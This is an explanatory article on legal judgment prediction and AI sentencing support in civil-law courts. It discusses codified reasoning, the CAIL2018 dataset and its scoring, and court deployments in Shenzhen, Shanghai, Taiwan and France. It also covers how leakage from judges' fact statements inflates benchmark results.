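# Automated Judgment Prediction and Sentencing Support in Civil-Law Systems: The Risks of Relying on Codified Statutes

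## How courts decide under a code, and what the software does

Legal judgment prediction uses software to predict the outcome of a court case from a written description of it. The outcome may be the article of law that applies, the criminal charge, the length of a prison sentence or the sum that one party must pay another. Sentencing support software shows a judge past sentences for similar offences, proposes a sentence, or warns that a planned one is unusual. Much of this work concerns civil-law systems, such as those of China, Germany, France, Korea and Taiwan, where the primary legal authority is written codes and statutes. "Civil law" in this sense is unrelated to civil cases, which are disputes between private parties under any system. A code seems well suited to software because its rules are already public, numbered and in writing, but how well suited depends on how much of a judge's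 decision those rules settle.

### A stolen bicycle

Courts in civil-law systems justify their decisions with a legal syllogism. The major premise is an article, a numbered provision of a code or statute. The minor premise is the facts of the case, and the conclusion is the legal consequence that the article attaches to such facts. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025) traces the pattern to the Roman jurist Ulpian.

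Suppose a man in Germany cuts the lock on a stranger's bicycle, rides it home and keeps it. Under section 242 of the German Criminal Code, anyone who takes another person's movable property, intending to appropriate it unlawfully, faces up to five years in prison or a fine. These conditions are called the elements of the offence, and the penalty applies only if all of them are met. The bicycle is movable and belonged to someone else, and the man took it intending to keep it, though he had no right to. He is therefore guilty of theft.

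Lawyers call this matching of facts to elements subsumption, and German law students learn to write it out in four steps. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems on German exam cases, lists the steps: name the provision to examine, define its elements, match the facts to each element, and state the result. German judges instead put the result first. According to the paper, only the written form is specific to Germany, since the same reasoning underlies the application of statutes across civil-law countries.

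Suppose the man swears that he meant to bring the bicycle back that evening. His intention is now a disputed fact, and the judge has to decide whether to believe him. According to *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024), judges in both civil-law and common-law countries establish the facts from the evidence, then apply the law to them. The paper adds that, in practice, judges usually settle the facts only when they reach the judgment.

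If the court believes him, the article changes too. Without an intention to appropriate, section 242 no longer applies, and the court turns to section 248b, on the unauthorised use of vehicles and bicycles. The maximum sentence there is three years, and prosecutors act only on request. If the owner had lent him the bicycle, section 246, on misappropriation, would probably apply. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (2025) makes the general point that a court must discover or determine both the rule and the facts before it can deduce a result.

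The cut lock may also affect the sentence. The code sets a higher penalty range, three months to ten years, for "especially serious cases" of theft, and one of its typical examples is stealing property guarded by a protective device, such as a bicycle lock. But the examples are only typical ones, and the higher range does not apply if the property is of "minor value", a term for which the provision gives no sum. Applying such wording requires a value judgment. Chinese law also has a good deal of open-ended wording. Article 264 of the Criminal Law, in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), allows anything from a fine to three years in prison for stealing a "relatively large" amount, three to ten years if the amount is "large" or there are "other serious circumstances", and ten years to life if it is "especially large" or the circumstances are especially serious.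 The article gives no figures in yuan.

And when all of this is settled, the judge still has to pick a number somewhere between three months and ten years.

Trained people differ in how they make these choices. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment by the German scholar Hufeld, who had 23 graders mark the same 15 beginners' law exams. On a scale of 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for each exam differed by 6.47 points on average. The graders all applied the same law, though grading exams is not the same as judging cases.

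### What courts use besides the code

A code is a statute that systematically sets out a whole field of law, such as criminal law or the law of contracts and property. Other statutes deal with narrower subjects. Legislatures make both, and in the classical civil-law view judges only apply them. Two articles of the French Civil Code show the tension in that view. A judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent or obscure risks prosecution for denial of justice, according to Petroff Law Firm's *Article 4 of the French Civil Code*. The next article, translated in the firm's *Article 5 of the French Civil Code*, forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. A French judge must therefore always decide the case, but the decision is not formally law for anyone else.

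Earlier judgments still matter under a code. The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, surveyed its member countries on this. According to its *Opinion N° 20 (2017)*, courts in civil-law countries have traditionally given weight to a consistent line of decisions rather than a single ruling. French lawyers call such settled case law *jurisprudence constante*, and German lawyers call it *ständige Rechtsprechung*. There is no formula for when a line of decisions becomes settled. The difference from binding precedent has been shrinking, because many supreme courts can now select cases in order to set a standard, and one judgment may be enough to do so.

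According to Germany's reply to the Consultative Council of European Judges' *Questionnaire for the preparation of the CCJE Opinion No. 20 (2017)* (2017), judges must follow statute, and a local court may lawfully depart from the view of the Federal Court of Justice. In practice, lower courts follow the federal courts "virtually without exception", since a judge who departs from them risks reversal on appeal. Rulings are formally binding in a few situations. When a higher court sends a case back, the lower court must follow its decision, and when the Federal Constitutional Court finds a statute incompatible with the constitution, its decision has the force of legislation.

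One of the two instruments China adds is the judicial interpretation, a set of general rules from the Supreme People's Court on how to apply a statute. These interpretations look much like legislation. A draft on the Company Law that the court opened for comment in September 2025 has 90 articles, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court Biweekly Developments* (2025). Another, issued jointly with the national prosecution service, covers attacks on police officers. Supreme People's Court Monitor observes that its contents show how confused lower courts and prosecutors had been about Article 277 of the Criminal Law. The sums missing from the theft article also come from a judicial interpretation. Some European supreme courts issue comparable binding statements. The European judges' council accepts that these make the law more uniform, but it dislikes them because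 they are made without a real case or parties to argue it, and it doubts that courts should make law in this way.

The other instrument is the guiding case, a past judgment that the Supreme People's Court publishes as a model. Under its 2010 provisions, only that court may select guiding cases (Supreme People's Court, 2010). Precedents in China are not generally binding, but courts must "refer to" guiding cases when they decide similar ones (Library of Congress, 2020). According to Reed Smith's *Discussion of the New SPC Guidance and its practical implications* (2020), a guiding case gives way to a later statute or judicial interpretation, and all other judgments are only material for the judge to consider. If a party relies on a guiding case, the court must state whether it follows that case and why.

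In a common-law system, such as that of England or the United States, earlier judgments are themselves a source of law. When a higher court settles a legal point, the courts below it must decide that point the same way, a principle known as *stare decisis*. These countries also have many statutes, but a higher court's reading of a statute binds the courts below it too. Lawyers try to show that the present case is or is not like an earlier one. *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (2020), an overview of computing research on law, describes predicting the judgment from facts and articles as the core task for civil-law systems, and matching similar cases as the core task for common-law ones. The German reply suggests that this division is less sharp.

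### Four outputs from one calculation

Suppose a program reads a description of the bicycle case and computes "theft, especially serious case, eight months". The purpose of that result depends on who receives it and when.

The software's output is a forecast when it is given to the defendant's lawyer before trial. Liu and colleagues note that litigants want to know their chances early enough to change their plans. A good forecast matches what the court will do, including its bad habits. If the local court punishes bicycle thieves more harshly than neighbouring courts do, the forecast should reflect that.

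When a judge sees the same eight-month figure before deciding, it is a recommendation, and the harsh habit behind it becomes a defect. The judge needs to know what sentence the law calls for, and past sentences are only evidence of that. Supporters hope such recommendations will make courts more consistent. They may, but a recommendation that copies a bad pattern leads courts to repeat it consistently.

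If the judge has already settled on a sentence of two years, the program can compare that with its own figure and warn that the ruling is unusual. It has measured only how rare the ruling is, and the ruling may be rare because it is mistaken or because this thief took the bicycle from a disabled child who needed it to get to school. Checking a judgment for legal error is a separate task, which *AR-BENCH* (2026) tests by having a model detect, classify and correct errors in judgments.

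A draft judgment has to set out the facts, the article applied and the reasoning that connects them, because the losing party and the appeal court will read it. Chinese researchers call this reasoning the "court view". *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) describes a collection of 66,904 civil cases in which annotators marked the judgment and its rationale, so that programs could learn to generate both together. A draft can reach the right result with reasons that do not support it, and scoring only the result will not reveal this.

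### CAIL2018: article, charge, prison term

In 1957 the political scientist Fred Kort published a mathematical method for predicting US Supreme Court decisions about the right to a lawyer. Early studies like this one covered small numbers of cases, which researchers coded by hand. Later researchers treated the problem as text classification, in which a program learns from labelled examples to assign one of a fixed list of labels to a new text. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a 2016 classifier by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of a particular article of the European Convention, and was right about 79% of the time.

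A Chinese dataset, *CAIL2018*, turned prediction under a code into a standard computing task. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) started from 5.7 million criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the official website for court decisions. They kept only judgments with a single defendant and dropped articles and charges that appeared fewer than 30 times, along with the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law, which are not specific to any charge. That left 2,676,075 cases, 183 articles and 202 charges. The program's input for each case is the judgment's description of the facts, which a judge wrote after deciding the case.

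The program must produce the article, the charge and the prison term in months. In a sample case, the defendant, Hu, falls under Article 234, the charge is intentional injury and the term is 12 months. As in court, the charge comes from the article, and the term has to lie within the range that the article allows, so an early mistake affects the later steps. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), the report on a competition held with the data, notes that programs easily confuse robbery and theft. Ordinary theft carries at most three years under Article 264, while robbery starts at three years under Article 263, so a program that confuses them is unlikely to propose a lawful sentence. *From Arraignment to Resolution* describes a 2024 system in which the predicted article limits the charges that the program may consider, and the charge limits the terms.

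### How to read the scores

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases that the program gets right. It can be high even when the program misses most cases of a less common offence. For example, if 90 of 100 cases are theft and 10 are robbery, a program that identifies two of the robberies and labels every other case theft has an accuracy of 92%, but it has missed eight of the ten robberies.

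Precision and recall measure performance on each charge. Precision for robbery is the share of the program's "robbery" answers that are correct, here 2 of 2, or 1.0. Recall is the share of real robberies that it finds, 2 of 10, or 0.2. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.33 for robbery. For theft, precision is 90 of 98, recall is 1.0 and F1 is 0.96. Macro F1 and micro F1 each summarize performance across charges in a single figure. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.65, and counts a rare charge as heavily as a common one. Micro F1 pools all the answers first, so common charges dominate. Here it equals the accuracy, 0.92.

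High overall accuracy can hide poor results on rare charges because a few charges make up most cases. In CAIL2018, the ten most common charges cover 79% of the cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. An early small neural network from Xiao and colleagues reached 97.6% accuracy on charges, but its average recall per charge was only 21.4%. In the competition that followed, the team that predicted charges best on the final test set had a micro F1 of 0.962 and a macro F1 of 0.836.

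Prison terms need a different measure because, when the real sentence is 12 months, a prediction of 11 is better than one of 60. The organisers added one month to both the predicted and the real term and compared their logarithms, which in effect scored the proportional error. A difference of up to 0.2 earned full marks, and larger differences earned less. With natural logarithms, predicting 15 months for a 12-month sentence loses a fifth of the mark, while predicting 144 months for a 120-month sentence, two years too long, loses nothing. The best result on the final test set was 77.7 out of 100, well below the results for articles and charges.

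These figures are now of historical interest. No program in that competition was a large language model, and none was given the text of the law to reason from. Researchers have moved on from those programs but still compete on shared datasets. Feng, Li and Ng (2026) complain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that most research still aims at better scores on the standard datasets and gives little thought to where the field should go.

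### Large language models and retrieval

A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. A classifier built on CAIL2018 can only choose among its 183 articles, so it cannot name an article that does not exist or one that parliament passed last month. It also gives no reasons. A model can discuss any article, explain its choice and draft the whole judgment, but it can also cite an invented provision, which is an article that does not exist or does not have the content attributed to it.

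The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the software searches a database of legal texts and adds what it finds to the prompt, so that the model need not rely on what it absorbed in training. The search can still fetch the wrong text, or the model can misapply the right one. Some systems combine older and newer methods. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* pairs a classifier with a large language model, which receives an article as the major premise and the facts as the minor premise and must determine whether they match.

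Nagl and colleagues tested how well models apply the syllogism without retrieval or other tools by giving 12 systems 581 published German exam cases. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked the answers, and a pass required 50 of 100 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 83% of the cases, GPT-5.4 78% and Claude Opus 4.7 76%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, passed 26%. The cases and their solutions were already public, so the training data may have included them, but the three leading models each passed at least 14 of 15 cases written specially for the test. All three now have stronger successors. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent prose can hide a failure to tie the facts to the elements.

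## Choosing which part of a judgment to hand to a machine

Even if a model passes a German law exam, that does not settle what a court should use it for, because judges spend much of their day on work that no exam covers, such as reading files, checking sums and typing orders. A court can let software search for legal texts, summarise the file, warn of faulty or unusual rulings, draft the reasons after the judge has decided, propose an outcome, or decide alone. The judge does less at each step. The largest change is from drafting reasons to proposing an outcome, because the judge then sees the machine's answer before deciding.

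### Searching the law and summarising the file

In the bicycle case, a search tool should bring up the articles on theft and on unauthorised use, and the judge then reads both. An irrelevant result wastes a minute, but a missing one is hard to notice. If the search returns only the theft article, nothing on the screen shows that a milder one exists. China's Supreme People's Court has a national platform of this kind, Faxin, which held 320 million pieces of legal data when it was presented in November 2024, according to China Daily's *SPC launches AI-generated platform to help judges, public* (2024). Sprick (2026) notes in *AI for China's Courts* that the Faxin model is the first large language model that the court itself owns.

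Summaries can save more time. 吴 (2026), in *从辅助办案到数智原生*, reports on a white paper that the courts of Shenzhen, in southern China, published in September 2026. Working through a file there could take a whole day, and in some situations it now takes less than an hour. In 第一财经's interview *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, recounted a senior company-law judge's remark that judges can overlook details even with full notes, while the AI does not forget.

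But a summary can drop a detail. Suppose a neighbour told the police that the man with the bicycle had said he would return it by evening. If the summary leaves this out, the judge may convict him of theft without considering it. The judge would find the gap only by reading the whole file, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Courts outside China also mostly use AI at this end of the scale. Judges at the higher regional court in Stuttgart have used a program, OLGA, to sort thousands of similar appeals about diesel emissions by features such as engine type. It outputs a handful of facts that anyone can check against the file. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court announced a more ambitious tool, MARIA, in December 2024. It drafts case reports and the summaries printed at the head of rulings for the justices and their staff to revise. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares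 how courts in Brazil, China and the United States use AI in judging, managing cases and dealing with the public.

### Warnings in Shanghai, checklists in Suzhou

Shanghai's courts put most of their effort into catching mistakes. 贾 (2024), president of the city's High People's Court, explains why in *论数字法院*. Chinese courts received 13 million cases in 2012 and more than 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges hardly grew. Appeals and spot checks catch errors late and haphazardly. Shanghai therefore broke down 4.83 million rulings from six years, along with the parties' written submissions, into more than 1.3 billion data points, which software can compare across cases.

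The checks come from judges who keep seeing the same mistake. The judge writes a rule for finding it and builds the check on a platform that needs little programming. The courts test the checks against the database and add the reliable ones to the case-management software, where they run automatically when a case reaches a certain stage, such as filing or closing. By June 2024 the city's courts had proposed more than 6,000 checks, built 1,390 and added just over 320 to the software.

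Some of these checks find errors that no single judge could see. When several people hurt in one traffic accident sue separately, each award may look correct even though the total exceeds the limit of the driver's compulsory insurance, so the software adds the awards up. Another check found 923 cases in which claimants were suspected of forging car sale contracts to collect the auction proceeds of licence plates held by defunct companies.

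Warnings have the advantage of coming after the judge has done the work, and the judge can check them against documents. But a system can only check for mistakes that somebody has already thought of, so a judgment that triggers no warning may still be unsound. False alarms also waste time and lead judges to dismiss warnings out of habit, which is presumably one reason why so few proposals have reached the courtroom.

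Another kind of warning is harder to verify. Shanghai's software also flags lawyers whose clients receive suspended sentences far more often than is normal, and sends their names to court leaders, who must examine those cases closely. The court treats the pattern as a corruption risk, but the lawyer may instead be good at choosing and arguing such cases. 贾 adds that judges now work under the platform's "gaze" and check and answer its alerts every day. Judges who stay near the average have fewer alerts to answer, which gives them a reason to stay there that is unrelated to the law.

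Suzhou, a city west of Shanghai, is known for handling cases element by element. Elements here are the standard facts that usually decide a type of case, a looser meaning than in the law of theft. In a loan dispute, they might be the sum lent, the interest rate and the repayments so far. 第一财经 describes the Suzhou approach only as mainly "element-based", but 贾 explains a similar method that Shanghai uses for its most standardised cases. In Shanghai, the software extracts the facts from the claim and the evidence, separates the disputed ones from the rest, and produces a judgment that is partly a filled-in form.

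A form keeps the machine's part small and easy to check, since a judge can catch a wrong interest rate by comparing it with the contract. But a form leaves out any fact it has no box for. If it has boxes only for sums and dates, and the lender obtained the signature by threats, the judge has to notice the threats unaided. The method therefore suits cases that are alike, and somebody still has to decide which cases those are.

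### Drafting after the decision: Shenzhen

Shenzhen chose to have AI assist judges throughout a case, especially in drafting reasons. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) calls this arguably the first systematic use of a large language model by any court to generate judicial opinions. Shenzhen's Intermediate People's Court started the project with a Chinese AI company in 2023 and assigned eleven judges to it full time. Liu Zhuang, who visited about twenty local judges and developers between July and November 2024, compares the eleven to product managers at a technology firm. The system went live for civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024, and modules for administrative and criminal cases followed.

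The developers started from a leading Chinese model of the time and trained it further on legal material:

- all national laws, administrative regulations and judicial interpretations in force
- judgments from China Judgments Online and from the People's Court Case Database, the top court's collection of reference cases
- legal books and academic papers
- questions and answers from Fadawang, an online legal question service run by the courts.

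At launch, the model had been trained on about two trillion Chinese characters and was about the size of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT. The courts have since upgraded it several times. The system also retrieves texts from legal databases, so Liu believes it almost never cites invented provisions.

Liu describes the system's three main functions. It summarises the facts from the claim, the defence and the evidence, and identifies the points in dispute. It suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, which the court considers most useful for less experienced judges. It also drafts the reasoning of the judgment. In 2026 the courts added agents, which plan their own steps to answer a judge's question using the case file.

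The judge first reaches a provisional decision, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. In the bicycle case, the judge would have to decide whether the man meant to keep the bicycle before asking for a draft. According to the white paper, the system may not generate a conclusion at one click, and the facts, the law and the result must all come from the judge. This order keeps the judge from seeing the machine's answer before forming a view. But the model will write good reasons for either answer, so a persuasive draft is not evidence that the judge chose correctly. Liu and Li worry that such a draft may even entrench the judge's first view, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence.

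Judges had used the system in more than 600,000 cases by mid-June 2026 and in more than 700,000 by the end of August. By then it had helped draft 678,000 documents and supported 269,000 hearings. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* reports that the average Shenzhen judge closed 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. At about three cases per working day, with hearings to hold as well, a judge probably could not check every draft against its file.

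The white paper also reports that the rate of appeals fell by 48% and the rate at which higher courts overturned judgments or sent them back fell by 65%. It attributes part of both declines to other reforms, such as specialised panels and changes in case management, and without a comparison group nobody can separate their effects from the software's. The reversal rate also has a blind spot, because the Intermediate Court hears appeals from the city's district courts and its judges use the same software. If a model makes the same mistake in the first draft and in the appeal draft, the reversal rate will not show it.

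What the judges told Liu is more useful for deciding where such a tool belongs. Many resisted it at first but came to use it often. Judges who handle small-loan cases were not interested, because their cases rarely need elaborate reasoning. Others found it weak on extremely complex cases, and one judge said it was not practical enough for either simple or extremely complex ones. Several long-serving judges of company cases disagreed, and had used it to draft reasons in many complex disputes.

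Better models will probably resolve only one of these two complaints. They may well cope with the hard cases, and today's models are far better than the one Shenzhen started with. But improved reasoning won't help with loan cases, which require almost no reasoning.

The Supreme People's Court has built the Shenzhen functions into the national case-handling platform. In September 2026, 23 intermediate and basic-level courts in 11 provinces were testing them, with a gradual national rollout to follow, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026). Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that the court's president, Zhang Jun, had warned in March that relying on algorithms puts judicial fairness at risk.

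Limited money and equipment may slow the rollout more than objections of principle do. Newsgd reports that Shenzhen's computers can handle about 700,000 cases a year. Chinese courts receive more than forty times that number. Liu doubts that the computing cost would be worth it for some courts in central and western China, which have lighter caseloads and less complete electronic files.

Taiwan tried automated drafting on a much smaller scale and stopped. The Judicial Yuan, its highest judicial body, developed a program with Chunghwa Telecom and planned a trial run for late September 2023, according to Taipei Times (2023). Liberty Times Net reported that the program used mT5, a language model Google released in 2020, and was trained on rulings from 1996 to 2021. It was to handle drunk driving and aiding fraud first, but Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*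 describes a test limited to drunk driving in two district courts. Drunk driving made up 21.4% of criminal cases in 2020, so saving even a little time on each judgment would have added up.

The Taiwan Bar Association and the Judicial Reform Foundation objected before the system test was over. Taipei Times (2023) quotes the Judicial Yuan's description of a tool that generates content from the indictment and analyses the facts and evidence in it. An indictment is the prosecutor's version of events. That hardly matters if a driver admits everything, but if the driver disputes the breath test, the draft would still begin from the prosecutor's account. Shenzhen's system, by contrast, also takes in the defence. The Judicial Yuan later suspended the tool.

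### Proposing an outcome: DataJust

France's justice ministry created the DataJust project to produce a free official guide to compensation for bodily injury, which victims, insurers, lawyers and judges could all consult. A decree of 27 March 2020 gave the ministry two years to develop the project's algorithm, using decisions from 2017 to 2019.

*DataJust* (2022), the closing presentation by the ministry's Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, explains what went wrong. Six lawyers marked up the decisions so that software could learn to extract the type of harm and the sums claimed, offered and awarded. Some judgments did not give the victim's date of birth, and others compensated kinds of harm that are not on the standard French list of injury losses. The worst problem was that the sum in the judgment was often not the value of the injury. Suppose a court values a cyclist's injuries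 at €100,000 but finds the cyclist half to blame. The award is €50,000, so a program that reads only the award would learn to value such injuries at half the court's figure. The team had to work out the full amounts by hand.

The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the decree authorising DataJust against a challenge by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. Two weeks later, on 13 January 2022, the ministry decided to drop the project, according to ActuIA, which cited the French outlet Acteurs Publics. The authorisation ran out that March. In June the ministry concluded that it could not guarantee entirely reliable results with the techniques of the time, and that close human supervision remained indispensable. The data also contributed to the project's failure. The ministry had used only appeal decisions, which ActuIA gives as a source of bias, since people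 who appeal are not a random sample of the injured.

A current model would interpret a passage about shared blame far better than the DataJust software did, but it still could not supply a date of birth that the judge had left out or data on cases that never went to appeal.

Models can also propose a result directly, without a table of past awards. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) asked several models to predict the European Court of Human Rights' decisions and reasons in 13 cases on freedom of assembly. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The strongest did impressively without any legal material, and adding passages retrieved from the court's own guide brought both results and reasons closer to the real judgments. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse acknowledge that the newer models may have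 seen the cases in training.

Like any recommendation, a model's proposal may make courts more consistent or repeat their bad habits. Engel and colleagues add that lawyers will learn to write submissions that push the model towards their client, a danger that a table of averages does not have. Some courts and prosecutors may be poorly prepared for this. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* includes a sentencing prediction system called Xiao Baogong in its list of AI tools, and describes training in such tools as "not mandatory or systematic".

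### Deciding alone

Estonia's "robot judge", the best-known example of a machine said to decide cases alone, never existed. In 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry was working on one for claims of less than €7,000, and news outlets around the world repeated the story. In 2022 the ministry published a denial, saying that it had no project to replace judges and was only looking for procedural steps to automate. Talks and articles still describe the robot judge as though it were in service.

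Engel and colleagues find only "traces" of real delegation to machines. They list Brazil, China, India, Alaska and the Dutch digital courts, but not Estonia.

There is a reasonable case for automating small, uncontested claims. When a customer has not paid a phone bill and does not contest it, a judge adds delay and cost but very little judgment. The errors differ from those in a contested trial, since the usual danger is that the customer moved and never saw the claim. Software that works only from the creditor's form would not detect that.

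Liu Zhuang told 第一财经 that he opposes letting AI decide contested cases for two reasons. The first is that AI cannot yet weigh complex evidence and reach its own decision, though this may change sooner than he expects. The second is that Chinese law holds judges responsible for their judgments for life, which would remain true however capable the software became. Public opinion seems to be on his side for now. 第一财经 cites a survey in which fewer than one in five Chinese internet users were willing to trust large language models in the justice system.

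### A test for choosing

Before handing a task to a machine, a court should ask whether anyone would notice a mistake, whether the court could undo it, and who would suffer from it in the meantime.

Recent American cases show how much the first question depends on the parties. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes, according to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*. A Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree that relied on fake case law. An invented quotation is fairly easy to find because anyone can look it up. An omission, such as a summary that leaves out the neighbour's statement, is harder to find because there is nothing to look up, and a defendant without a lawyer may not know that the statement mattered.

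A court can order a wrong award to be repaid, but it cannot give back time spent in prison. Some errors are so easy to undo that software should check for them continuously. In Shanghai, for example, software checks for debtors who have paid in full but are still on the court's list of people barred from luxury spending.

The third question is uncomfortable for courts because the judge who uses the tool saves time while someone else bears most of the risk. Holding the judge formally responsible only partly corrects this imbalance. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, notes that lawyers who make such mistakes face sanctions, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law."

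Delegating a whole decision to a machine can be safer than delegating part of one. Automatically issuing an order for an unpaid €50 bill, which the debtor can cancel by objecting, is safer than having a machine summarize the evidence in a murder trial.

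## Supplying the facts of the case

Software that issues an order for an unpaid phone bill can take its facts from the creditor's form. In a contested case the facts are not agreed, and the software would have only the parties' evidence and rival accounts to work from. Researchers can download millions of finished judgments but can rarely get the case files behind them, so most researchers leave out the evidence. They give a program the facts as a finished judgment states them and have it predict that judgment's result, as in CAIL2018.

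Testing a program on judges' accounts of the facts is fair if the people who will use it can supply similar accounts, as a judge can who has settled the facts and wants a draft of the reasons. A program that does well on this test may do much worse for a defence lawyer three months before trial, who has no such account to type in.

### One file, two accounts

*LexPilot* (2026), a test of how well AI systems advise laypeople, describes the four parts of a Chinese civil judgment: header, facts, reasoning and results. The facts are what the court accepted after the parties challenged each other's evidence.

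Suppose the file on the stolen bicycle contains the following:

- camera footage of the man cutting the lock with bolt cutters
- a neighbour's statement that he said he would return the bicycle by evening
- a police report that officers found it in his cellar the next morning
- the man's own statement that he had fallen asleep.

A judge who convicts him of theft may write, "The defendant brought bolt cutters, cut the lock, rode the bicycle home and hid it in his cellar, where police recovered it the next day." A judge who believes him may write, "The defendant took the bicycle to get home and told a neighbour he would return it by evening. He fell asleep, and police collected it the next morning."

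Neither version contradicts the file or mentions a verdict. But in the conviction, "found in his cellar" becomes "hid in his cellar" and the neighbour is left out. A program could pick the right article from either version without weighing any evidence. A real conviction would normally also state that he meant to keep the bicycle. The judge is doing nothing improper, since this part of a judgment exists to support the result.

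For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts paired what a client believed with what the court found. In 264 Chinese cases, the two sides disputed an average of 70% of the facts. The share is probably lower in ordinary cases, because the experts chose cases with enough contested material to study.

### How much the leak is worth

The European Court of Human Rights publishes summaries of some complaints before it decides them, so programs can be tested on facts written before and after the judgment. *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reports a 2021 experiment in which the best program, an older type of neural network, had an F1 of 0.92 on facts taken from final judgments and 0.64 on facts available beforehand. The score may have been lower on the early documents because they lack the judge's wording, because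 they lack facts that emerged later, or both.

To isolate the effect of the wording, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained a simple program on the 5,000 most common three-word phrases in summaries of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims. The AI model DeepSeek flagged 200 of these phrases as likely to give away the result, such as "claimant failed to". A program that saw only those 200 phrases had a macro F1 of 0.56, against 0.62 for one that saw all 5,000. Law doctoral students who read the same summaries scored about 0.51. The program still scored 0.62 when the team retrained it without the 200 phrases.

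Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers audit them for such phrases. This is only partly reassuring, because deleting "claimant failed to" removes a giveaway but cannot restore what the judge left out, such as any mention of a neighbour. The flagging was also rough, since DeepSeek agreed with a law professor on only 53% of a sample of 30 phrases. The summaries came from an earlier project that had told a model to leave out the outcomes, so raw judgments probably leak more.

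### Twelve papers out of 171

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023. Of these, 78 concerned Chinese courts. Their main criterion was whether the researchers had tested the program on information that its users would have before the decision. They accept training a program on finished judgments, but not testing it on them.

Only 12 papers, about 7%, met this criterion, and three more had private data that nobody could check. Those 12 papers reported scores between 56% and 79%. Papers that used facts from judgments often reported more than 90%, and one on French courts reported 99%. Medvedeva and McBride regard those higher scores as the results of classifying decided cases, whose outcomes a lawyer can already find in the judgments.

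Progress since then has been uneven. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, found that few researchers were trying to build programs that predict future decisions, and that newer systems merely added explanations to outputs that still were not predictions. *LegalEvolver* (November 2026) gave a model tools to search statutory articles, judicial interpretations, sentencing guidelines and past cases, but still took its cases from CAIL2018. *ChJGBench* (2026) also supplies the court's findings and has the model write the reasoning and the ruling. This is a reasonable test of drafting for a judge who has already settled the facts, but it does not test forecasting.

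Other recent datasets use material from earlier in the case. For *LexIssue* (2026), GPT-4o reconstructed the parties' claim and defence forms from the judge's retelling. The reconstructed forms cover both sides of the dispute, but include only what the judge chose to repeat. *JusticeAxis* (2026) supplies audio, images and written evidence, along with candidate statutes and comparable precedents.

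The most careful forecasting test, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi et al., 2026), followed 102,721 US civil cases through 835,190 filings and orders. A language model extracted information from the documents. At each filing, a conventional statistical program estimated the chances of a win, a loss or a settlement from what was on record by then, without the text of any statute. The researchers trained the program on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

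The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always answering "settlement". For about one filing in twenty, the program gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, and 95% to 97% of those forecasts were correct. That is useful to a litigant, though far from the near-perfect scores on facts written by judges. Among cases of a given length, forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew.

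Lera and colleagues could run this test because American courts make the parties' filings available while a case is going on. Access to filings depends on each country's policy on court records and has little to do with precedent. British employment tribunals belong to a common-law system, yet researchers can rarely get the parties' forms from them either.

### Starting from the evidence

Liu and colleagues built a similar test for a civil-law system in *Legal Fact Prediction*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025. They collected 657 Chinese civil cases of ten kinds, including leases, inheritance and unpaid wages. GPT-4o extracted the plaintiff's claims and both sides' evidence from the judgments, and people checked the results. For each claim, a model had to predict whether the court would grant it in full, grant it in part or reject it.

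The models worked from three kinds of input: the evidence alone, the evidence plus the facts they had predicted from it, or the facts as the judge had stated them. None of these inputs included the text of the law. The table gives the percentage of claims that the four general-purpose models got right.

| Model | Evidence alone | Evidence and predicted facts | Judge's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
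| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |

On average, these models scored 3.7 percentage points lower when they worked from evidence alone, and predicting the facts first recovered 1.4 of those points. Liu and colleagues report these as relative figures, a loss of 7.42% and a recovery of 38.5%. Two small models trained specially on legal material got only about a third of the claims right, fewer than a program that always answered "granted in full" would.

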